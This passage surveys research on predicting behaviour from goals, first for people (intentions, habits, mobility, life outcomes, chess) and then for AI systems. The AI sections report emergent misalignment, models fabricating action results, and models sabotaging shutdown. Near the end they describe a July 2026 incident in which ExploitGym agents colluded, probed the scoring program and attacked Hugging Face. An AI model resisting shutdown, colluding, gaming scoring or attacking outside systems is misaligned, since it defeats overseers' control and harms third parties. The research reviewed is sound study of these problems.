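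The score depends on which goals the observer thinks to measure. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. A system may also get a misleadingly low score if the observer leaves out what it is aiming at. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, since any score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept much of this, since on his view the observer chooses which pattern to use but does not decide whether predictions based on it succeed.

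MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations where someone measured it. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves differ and they therefore spend their time in different places. The wrong goal may also predict behaviour in familiar conditions because it happens to coincide with the real one there.

### Shah's objection

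The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a related problem in a comment on jbkjr's essay. People who argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction claim that a system will do something it has never done before. They usually reason that it has the wrong goal and will pursue it in new circumstances. But if "has a goal" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, it is unclear why the stance should predict well in circumstances where its goal would require human extinction, since nobody has observed the system in them.

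Shah thought the stance alone was not enough to answer this. He suggested looking for an answer in how the system works internally, in trends across existing systems, or in the kinds of solution that training tends to produce. His objection applies equally when an AI system's behaviour in tests fits a harmless goal, because that alone doesn't explain why the system would act on the goal elsewhere.

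jbkjr replied that "reliably predictable" can include new situations, so an intentional model has to work there too before the system counts as an agent. Building such a model requires assumptions about the system's internal structure and training, which jbkjr regards as additions to the intentional stance and not as a replacement for it. This keeps Dennett's definition of an agent but concedes Shah's main point, since the added assumptions do the work of predicting the new behaviour.

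In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that a system shaped by selection can follow good rules of reasoning without having them written down anywhere inside it, just as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics. This gives a reason to expect sensible, goal-directed behaviour in conditions like those that shaped the system. It gives much less reason to expect a particular goal to carry over into unfamiliar conditions. In Park's example, the goal of having children predicts much less of people's sexual behaviour now than it did before birth control.

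An observer can also change the conditions and see whether the predictions still hold. Dennett imagines a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning affects the crowd more than changing its typeface, as we would expect if the sign works through what people believe and want. Another commenter on jbkjr's essay mentioned a metal ball that seems to be an agent because a magnet controls it. Removing the magnet would end that appearance. Swapping the machines in the corridor tests the walker in the same way. If she knows about the swap and steps left, she is not a machine that always steps right.

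A goal that has predicted behaviour through many such changes deserves more trust than one that has fitted a single setting, though no series of changes covers every future situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent may do in environments where nobody has observed it. The bounds assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, and they set a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone.

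Dennett thinks that two good intentional models can disagree about the most important case. He imagines that Brown and Jones predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella about equally well over the years, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can count it as one of his expected errors, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. He allows that enough detail about her might have revealed the outcome earlier, but Brown and Jones would have had to switch from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance to use it, which would have taken much more effort.

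## How well people can be predicted

Beth told Park that people's goals, habits, tendencies and knowledge make them predictable, but she gave no figures. Researchers in several fields have quantified parts of her claim. Some of their predictions are nearly as good as the same information allows, while others are barely better than guessing.

### Stated intentions

The most direct test is to ask people what they intend to do and check later whether they did it. The psychologist Paschal Sheeran reviewed such studies in 2002 and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, according to McDermott (2016). Intentions therefore accounted for 28% of the variance in behaviour (0.53² ≈ 0.28). If both measures follow a bell curve, someone with a stronger intention than the median has a 68% chance of also doing more than the median person, compared with 50% if intention and behaviour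 were unrelated.

The link is weaker for exercise. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 109 samples with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41, which lowers the 68% to about 63%. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of flu vaccination in Hong Kong, reports Sheeran's finding that about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so. That rate needs to be compared with the behaviour of people who don't intend to act, who may act much less often.

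A correlation between intention and behaviour doesn't show that the intention produced the behaviour. Someone who has run every morning for years intends to run tomorrow and probably will, but she might do so out of habit. Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore collected 47 experiments for *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). In each one, researchers randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

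Stated intentions predict behaviour moderately well in these results, but the results probably understate how well a full intentional model can predict it. A questionnaire records only what people say they intend, while the model also uses what they know and what they usually do. Psychologists also study behaviours such as exercise and vaccination because people often fail to follow through on them, and have little reason to test intentions that people reliably carry out, such as going home after work.

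The studies also mostly concern intentions to perform a specific action. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* distinguishes these from goals, such as getting fit. A person who gives up running and takes up swimming has abandoned the intention to run but may still have the goal of getting fit.

### Habits and movements

In 2002 Wendy Wood and colleagues asked people to record every hour what they were doing. Between a third and a half of the acts counted as habitual, meaning that the person did them almost every day in the same setting. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, obtained higher figures by asking separately whether habit had started an act and whether the person then carried it out without thinking. They prompted 105 volunteers in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week and received 3,755 reports. Of all the acts reported, habit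 had started 65%, and people carried out 88% without thinking.

The volunteers described 46% of their acts as both habitual and intended. For acts like these, an observer who knows only the habit will often make the same prediction as one who knows only the goal. However, the figures are self-reports, and they don't measure how many acts anyone could predict, because an observer can predict a habitual act only by knowing the habit and expecting its cue.

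People also tend to leave habits out of their explanations. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied helping in an experiment with 809 adults and coffee drinking among 112 students. Habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood, but participants underestimated its influence. If observers make the same mistake about others, everyday intentional models rely too much on what people want and too little on what they usually do.

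The best-known estimate of how far routine makes people predictable comes from mobile phone records. Song and colleagues (2010) used three months of records from 50,000 people, according to *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018). The tower that handled each call shows roughly where the person was. Song and colleagues put the upper limit on predictability at 93% and the lower limit at 70%, which is about how often an observer would be right by always naming the place where the person is usually found at that hour of the week.

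Nobody had predicted people's movements with 93% accuracy. The figure is a theoretical ceiling, which they calculated from the entropy of each person's movements. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. If S is the uncertainty about the next location given all the earlier ones, and N is the number of places the person visits, the ceiling Π is the solution of

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

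The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The last term measures the uncertainty about where the person is if that guess is wrong, assuming all the other places are equally likely. For someone who visits 50 places and has an entropy of 0.8 bits, the ceiling is about 93%.

Later work showed how much the result depends on the question:

- Much of the 93% comes from people staying put. If a woman changes location four times a day and an observer guesses every hour that she will be where she was an hour ago, he is right 20 times out of 24, or 83% of the time. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) removes this effect by asking only about the next place a person will go, and puts the ceiling at about 71%.
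- Records from services where users announce that they have arrived somewhere give lower ceilings still. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) reports typical values of about 40% for one service, Gowalla, and 50% for another, Weeplaces. Some Gowalla users never went back to any place they had recorded.
- The method of estimating entropy may be biased in the other direction. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) argues that it overestimates the uncertainty when records are short, which makes the ceiling too low.

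The upper limit on predictability is therefore unsettled even for a single data set. The large gap between 93% and 71% still makes sense, because it is easier to predict where someone will be in an hour than where they will go when they next move.

### How much of the predictable part a theory captures

A theory may predict badly because it is a poor theory, or because the available information does not determine the answer. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate the two by calculating a theory's completeness:

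completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

Each E is an average prediction error. E_naive is the error of a simple guess, and E_best is the lowest error any method could achieve with the same information. To estimate E_best, Fudenberg and colleagues look up what other people did in exactly the same situation and predict the average or most common response. This requires data in which each situation recurs many times.

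In one example, 179 students in Zurich stated the sure payment they thought each of 50 lotteries was worth. The naive guess, the lottery's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory assumes that people distort probabilities. In the version fitted to these data, a 5% chance counts as about 10% and an even chance as about a third. The theory's error was 67.38, and the lookup method's was 65.58. The theory therefore reduced the error by 36.43 out of a possible 38.23, which makes it 95% complete. Expected utility theory, which leaves probabilities undistorted, was only 11% complete.

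Most of the remaining error arose because students gave different answers to the same lottery, while the theory predicts the same answer for everyone. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to a few lotteries and predicted their other answers, the error of the lookup method fell to 55.45, lower than any theory that predicts the same answer for everyone could achieve.

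Their second example is closer to an intentional model. Two players who have never seen a game before each choose A, B or C at the same time. In one of the games, the first player receives these points:

| First player's choice | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B | Opponent chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 100 | 60 |

A player who wants points and thinks the opponent will choose at random should choose C, which averages 63 points, compared with 40 for A and 33 for B. A player who expects the opponent to reason this way should choose A, which earns 70 points against C, the most of any choice. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes a mixture of such players. In these data, its prediction always matched the first kind of reasoning, so a simpler model with one goal and one crude belief would have predicted the same choices.

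| What the theory predicted | Naive error | Theory's error | Best error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices in 359 games with no obviously inferior option | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First choices in 175 games where one option is much better against a random opponent | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| The eighth "coin toss" in a made-up sequence | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

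For games, the error is the proportion of wrong predictions. The model predicted very accurately when the payoffs clearly favoured one option and less accurately when they didn't.

In the third task, people tried to invent sequences that looked like tosses of a fair coin. Knowing this goal helps an observer predict that about half the tosses will be heads, but hardly helps predict the next toss. The next toss is predictable only through people's tendencies, such as avoiding long runs. The better of two published theories about these tendencies captured 14% of the predictable part, while simply counting the heads in the first seven tosses captured 59%. Even the best method reduced the error by only about 2%, so the invented tosses were almost as random as people intended.

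A high completeness score can also mean that a theory is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2023), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, tested theories on artificial data and found that some theories with few adjustable numbers are very flexible. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter score, which lowers a theory's completeness if many settings of those numbers would fit badly.

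In all these tests, researchers fitted and evaluated the theory on the same kind of task. A score of 95% is therefore little evidence of how well the theory would predict choices between lotteries with more than two outcomes, and even less evidence of how well it would predict someone's choice of pension. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that economic theories may predict behaviour in new tasks better than machine-learning methods that beat them on familiar ones, but they did not test this.

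### Six years ahead

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict much further ahead. The data came from a study that has followed thousands of American children, born around 2000 in large cities, and their families. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the period from the child's birth to age nine. The researchers used these to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half of the families while they built their models, and the organisers kept the others for testing.

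The organisers scored valid entries from 160 teams by R², which is 0 for a method that always guesses the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if one always guessed the average. The best entries did only slightly better than a standard statistical model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

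The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and the teams did poorly on the same families. For eviction, layoffs and job training, the largest errors were for the families that experienced the event. A model can have a low average error on a rare event and still miss nearly every case.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exercise with 484 outcomes from the same study, because the original six might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell and colleagues trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, though some were much more predictable than others. Even for the most predictable ones, the selected models typically did little better than a very simple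 method. These results come from half of the families, and the researchers plan to repeat the analysis with the other half.

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best entry predicted. On the four-point American scale, where 4 is best:

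- Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had moved to the basement that term, where he played video games instead of working.
- Lola had a predicted average of 3.04 but reported 3.75. A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt had supported her and her mother in ways that the survey did not record.
- Hennessey had a predicted average of 2.71 but reported 1.25. At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which did not convey how bad the relationship was.

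Lundberg and colleagues divide the prediction error into two parts, one of which arises because children with identical survey answers have different outcomes. They call this part "irreducible error", a standard statistical term unrelated to computational irreducibility. Its size depends on what the researchers measured, so a better question about Hennessey's mother might have reduced it. Computational irreducibility would remain even if the researchers had measured everything.

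The other part, learning error, arises because researchers have too few cases to work out what the answers imply. Even if every variable had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, and the teams had 2,121 families to learn from. The lookup method can't work with so few families for so many combinations, so nobody knows how complete the best entries were. Adding variables may reduce the first part of the error but increase learning error.

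The Challenge is stronger evidence against long-range prediction from survey data than against intentional models. The teams did not have an up-to-date account of what each 15-year-old wanted and knew, and nobody chose some of the decisive events, such as the death of one girl's father, after which her schooling went off course. Charles's case fits an intentional model quite well. Anyone who knew his mother, and knew about the games and the basement, could have predicted that he would have a bad term and that she would put a stop to it when she found out. She did, and he says he got As in later years. The prediction of 3.15 was wrong for that term but a better guide to his schooling as a whole, because his mother wanted him to do well and corrected the deviation.

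Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions to be more accurate over very short periods, such as a day, and for outcomes that closely follow their past values. They think most predictions that policymakers want are of neither kind.

### Predictors that learn from human choices

Machine-learning models can predict some human choices better than established theories can. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and ten million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far.

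Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Many of these are intentional models, such as one kind that describes a gambler who keeps a running estimate of what each slot machine pays and usually plays the one that seems better. According to the commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than the cognitive models did in 159 of the 160 experiments.

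Critics have asked what Centaur learned. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported in May 2026 on a later test in which researchers removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. On the four tasks tested, chosen because Centaur had done best on them, it still generally outperformed the cognitive models. It cannot have been predicting participants' choices from the goals in their instructions. It probably used patterns in their past choices, such as repeating or alternating, that continue whatever the task is.

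Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than predicting a whole session. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), researchers had Centaur generate whole sessions, basing each choice on its own earlier choices rather than a real participant's. The resulting behaviour diverged systematically from human behaviour. Without a participant's real choices to correct the model's estimate of that person, its errors can build up.

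Another objection is that Centaur explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs does not show that a model produces them by a similar process. Both points matter to psychologists, but neither counts against Centaur as a predictor. Its predictions may also help with explanation. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built theories from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and some of what they learned carried over to experiments with people.

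Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because everyone knows the goal and servers record every move. Engines such as Stockfish and Leela look for the best move. Using one to predict a person's moves amounts to taking Dennett's intentional stance and assuming the person plays perfectly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks trained to predict the moves of players at different skill levels. They have an architecture like Leela's but learn from human games and don't search ahead.

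At its best, Maia predicted a little over half of the moves, and Leela somewhat under half. Picking one of about 30 legal moves at random would be right about 3% of the time. Knowing a player's goal therefore makes their moves much easier to predict, and knowing how people of a given strength typically play adds several percentage points of accuracy. Maia was also better at predicting serious mistakes, for which an engine that assumes good play is least useful.

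More accurate models have followed, and *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3, the version in *Chessformer* (2026), as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. Knowing about the individual improves predictions here, as it did with the lotteries. According to *Matilda*, adapting Maia to one player raised its accuracy by four to five percentage points when it had at least 5,000 of the player's games to learn from, but did not work with about 1,000. A newer method needs only about 20 games because it starts from players with a similar style.

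Nobody knows how close these models are to the highest possible accuracy, because most chess positions occur only once, so nobody can tabulate how often players choose each move. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that counting matched moves ignores the natural variability of human decisions. If a player is equally likely to choose either of two moves, no predictor can be right about her choice more than half the time.

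As with AlphaZero, the result of a game is much easier to predict than its moves. The Elo rating system gives each player one number, which goes up after wins and down after losses. A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 91% of the available points over many games, with a draw counting as half a win. The rating doesn't describe how she thinks, but it gives a useful prediction when combined with the assumption that both players want to win.

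Centaur and Maia support Beth's conclusion but weaken her explanation of it. They show that human choices contain a good deal of regularity, which can be used to predict them without reproducing a brain. They also show that goals are not the only basis for prediction and, in laboratory tasks, often not the best. But much of what they learn is what Beth called habits and tendencies, and Maia sorts players by skill, which is a form of knowledge. The results count more against an intentional model that assumes people efficiently pursue their goals than against one that includes how they usually behave.

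Centaur and Maia learned from millions of choices in tasks much like the ones they were tested on. Neither is as simple as the description "she wants to catch the six o'clock train", which an observer can also apply in a new city with a different timetable.

### Time span, familiarity and irreducibility

Intentional models of people work best over minutes to days, in settings the observer understands, and for predicting what someone will try to achieve or which of a few options they will choose. They are less reliable for exact actions. For intentions that take effort to carry out, such as exercising more, their predictions are right more than half the time but far from certain. They can still be useful over years if the person keeps the goal and can recover from setbacks, but not if the outcome depends on events nobody foresaw.

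There is little evidence on how well people can be predicted in unfamiliar settings. Most of the studies tested predictions on people and tasks similar to those the predictors had learned from. Habit accounts for much of the predictors' success, and it is the part of the model least likely to hold in new surroundings. Everyday experience suggests that people can predict what a friend will want in a place neither has visited, but the studies of intentions, lotteries, movements and chess did not measure this.

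None of the results shows whether people are computationally reducible or irreducible. The failures in the Fragile Families Challenge came from missing information and too few cases, which would also make a reducible system hard to predict. The successes don't show that people are reducible, because they concern single choices, places and outcomes rather than exact states. Centaur predicts a choice with one pass through 70 billion weights, while a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. This is a shortcut to predicting the choice, but it doesn't show whether there is also a shortcut to predicting the thoughts that led to it.

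## How well goals and character predict the behaviour of AI systems

People predict one another using a lifetime of experience with other people. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, which may differ greatly from the people whose writing they learned from. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether goals and character predict what these models do. The most convincing tests are predictions made before the result is known, because an explanation written afterwards can fit the facts equally well and still predict nothing new.

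### Preferences that fit together

If a language model has stable goals, its answers to separate questions about its preferences should be consistent with each other. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer. They used the answers to fit a utility function, which gives each event a number for how much the model values it.

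A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the fitted value of each event is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The predicted chance that the model chooses event x over event y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose three events have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of ½. The model should then choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. With equal variances, anyone who knows the first two figures can calculate the last one without asking the model. There are 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 events, but the function has only 1,000 adjustable numbers. If it correctly predicts pairs left out of the fitting, it has found a pattern in Dennett's sense.

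The function predicted such pairs more accurately for larger models. These models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. In 20 short scenarios, larger models also tended to value a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending. That pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the formula was not simply flexible enough to fit anything.

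These are predictions of new answers, but to questions of the same kind. A harder test used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore successfully predicted answers in a new format, although the models were still only saying what they would do. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own values had changed, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show that present models resist such changes.

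The wording of a question also affects a model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, to cancel the effect of order. A model that always chose option A would then appear indifferent between every pair of events, even though anyone who knew its habit could predict every answer. The combined figures may therefore be less useful for predicting a model's next reply, even if they may better reflect what it values overall.

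A larger change of wording can reverse the apparent preference. GPT-4o's choices between pairs of options implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but when asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's. A utility function fitted to one kind of question therefore may not predict the model's answers to another kind, let alone its actions.

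### Character as a predictor

Some changes in behaviour are hard to explain by any particular goal. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model they had trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, though the training data mentioned neither. Researchers call this spread of bad conduct from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

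In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explain it as a change of character. A language model first learns to predict the next words in a huge body of text. To continue a story or a web forum argument, it has to represent what the people involved believe and want, so it learns to simulate many characters. Further training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users see.

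On this view, we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply in that situation. Training makes the Assistant more like that character. A programmer who secretly puts security flaws into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the customer has asked for insecure code, perhaps to practise finding flaws, writing it shows only that the programmer follows instructions. When researchers added such requests to the training examples, the wider misconduct did not appear, even though the code was the same.

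That contrast is good evidence, because a theory based only on the code would predict the same outcome in both cases. But the contrast and emergent misalignment, which Marks and colleagues describe as surprising, were both known before they published their account. The idea that language models simulate characters dates to at least 2022, so someone could have used it to predict both results, but Marks and colleagues do not cite anyone who did.

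The explanation is also rather flexible. A model trained to give wrong medical advice could be learning to play someone malicious or someone sarcastic, and we cannot predict from the theory which will predominate. Marks and colleagues are similarly flexible in explaining behaviour unlike any person's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and failed, as authors may give a clever character their own mistakes. This may be right, but if we attribute human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to a poor portrayal, few observations can count against the theory. They say they are unsure how completely it explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

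It does make some testable predictions. Companies often give an assistant confidential instructions. Marks and colleagues predict that training the assistant to deny knowing these instructions will make it more willing to lie about other things, while training it to say that it can't reveal them will not. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on each reply, and comparing how often they lie on unrelated subjects.

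If the Assistant borrows from the AI characters in its training text, stories about well-behaved AI systems should improve its behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues that gives this prediction some support. Tice and colleagues increased the number of descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour in the text models first learned from, and the finished assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse.

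### Consistent errors and random ones

An intentional model is most useful when a system's mistakes follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models by asking each question at least 30 times. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the proportion of the error that comes from variance.

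Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A system that outputs 7 or 13 at random, with equal probability, has the same squared error, but its average is right, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A system that outputs 11 or 15 with equal probability has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or 31%. An observer who has seen the first system make one mistake can predict the next one exactly. For the second system, he can predict that each answer will be off by 3, but not whether it will be too high or too low.

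Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this formula to multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. They used three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family of open models, which come in several sizes.

The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This does not show that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model whose reasoning has gone off track may both write more and reach more varied answers. When they deliberately allowed models more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

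Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend when they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

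Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. Averaging 32 independent answers divides the variance by 32. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with others.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements support this only indirectly, because bias and variance describe outcomes, not intentions. A system that tried to deceive every user and succeeded half the time would show high variance even though its aim never changed, while a harmless system that always misread the same instruction would show only bias. The measurements were also limited to tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate as models become more capable if training rewards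 the wrong thing.

When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time. Their results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, which concern averages over many answers, because a model can have stable average preferences even when its next answer to a question like that is hard to predict.

### Ability that models do not use

Even an observer who knows what a system is aiming for, and how capable it is, may expect too much of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model applies to the goal it has been given:

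goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would achieve by making full use of the abilities it showed in separate, simpler tests. A score of 1 means the model does as well as those abilities allow, so a weak model can also score 1.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The measurements were deliberately unreliable. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block was typically wrong by 0.8 centimetres, but an average of 16 readings would typically be wrong by only 0.2. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. If a model can measure well enough to average 17 centimetres but achieves only 16.5, its goal-directedness is 0.75, because it gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres.

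Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1 for goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Many could estimate a block's height fairly well when this was the whole task, but took too few measurements when it was part of a larger one. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. However, each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, so measuring it on one task could help predict performance on another, just as knowing that a colleague is careless can help predict how they will do a new task.

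Everitt and colleagues could not properly test models trained to reason at length, because those models often made up the results of their own actions. The scores may therefore be a poor guide to more recent agents, which can work on a task for days.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language-model agent coped well when researchers altered its environment without making the task harder. The agent also coped with tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first. But goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task influenced its behaviour. An intentional model that included only the assigned goal would have predicted how the agent coped with the altered environments, but not how it responded to the irrelevant cues.

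### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals, risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. They say those earlier researchers were too ready to attribute human traits to the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. A chimpanzee that signs "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan may have invented a name for it, or may have named the water and the bird separately. A transcript in which a language model appears to scheme can be just as ambiguous.

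Given this criticism, researchers can still explain an AI system's behaviour by its goals, but they need to compare that explanation with others. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made such a comparison in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had given language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

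Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. The model seemed to treat finishing the problems as its main instruction and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering. A model that wanted to survive would still have had as much reason to interfere.

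Both explanations attribute a goal to the model, so the experiment does not count against intentional models in general. It helps us choose between these two, as telling the walker where to find the coffee did in the corridor example. The right explanation may also vary between models and prompts. Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when instructed not to, so ambiguous instructions do not explain every case.

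### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a much larger test of whether intentional models can predict what AI agents will do. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to communicate had tasks that were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended.

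METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. AI systems read the agents' written reasoning and listed every apparent motive:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
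| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The analysis also assigned each agent one main motive, which was to understand the scoring program in about 60% of cases and to find solutions or other agents' records in about 30%. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to know how the scoring worked and were less interested in stealing answers.

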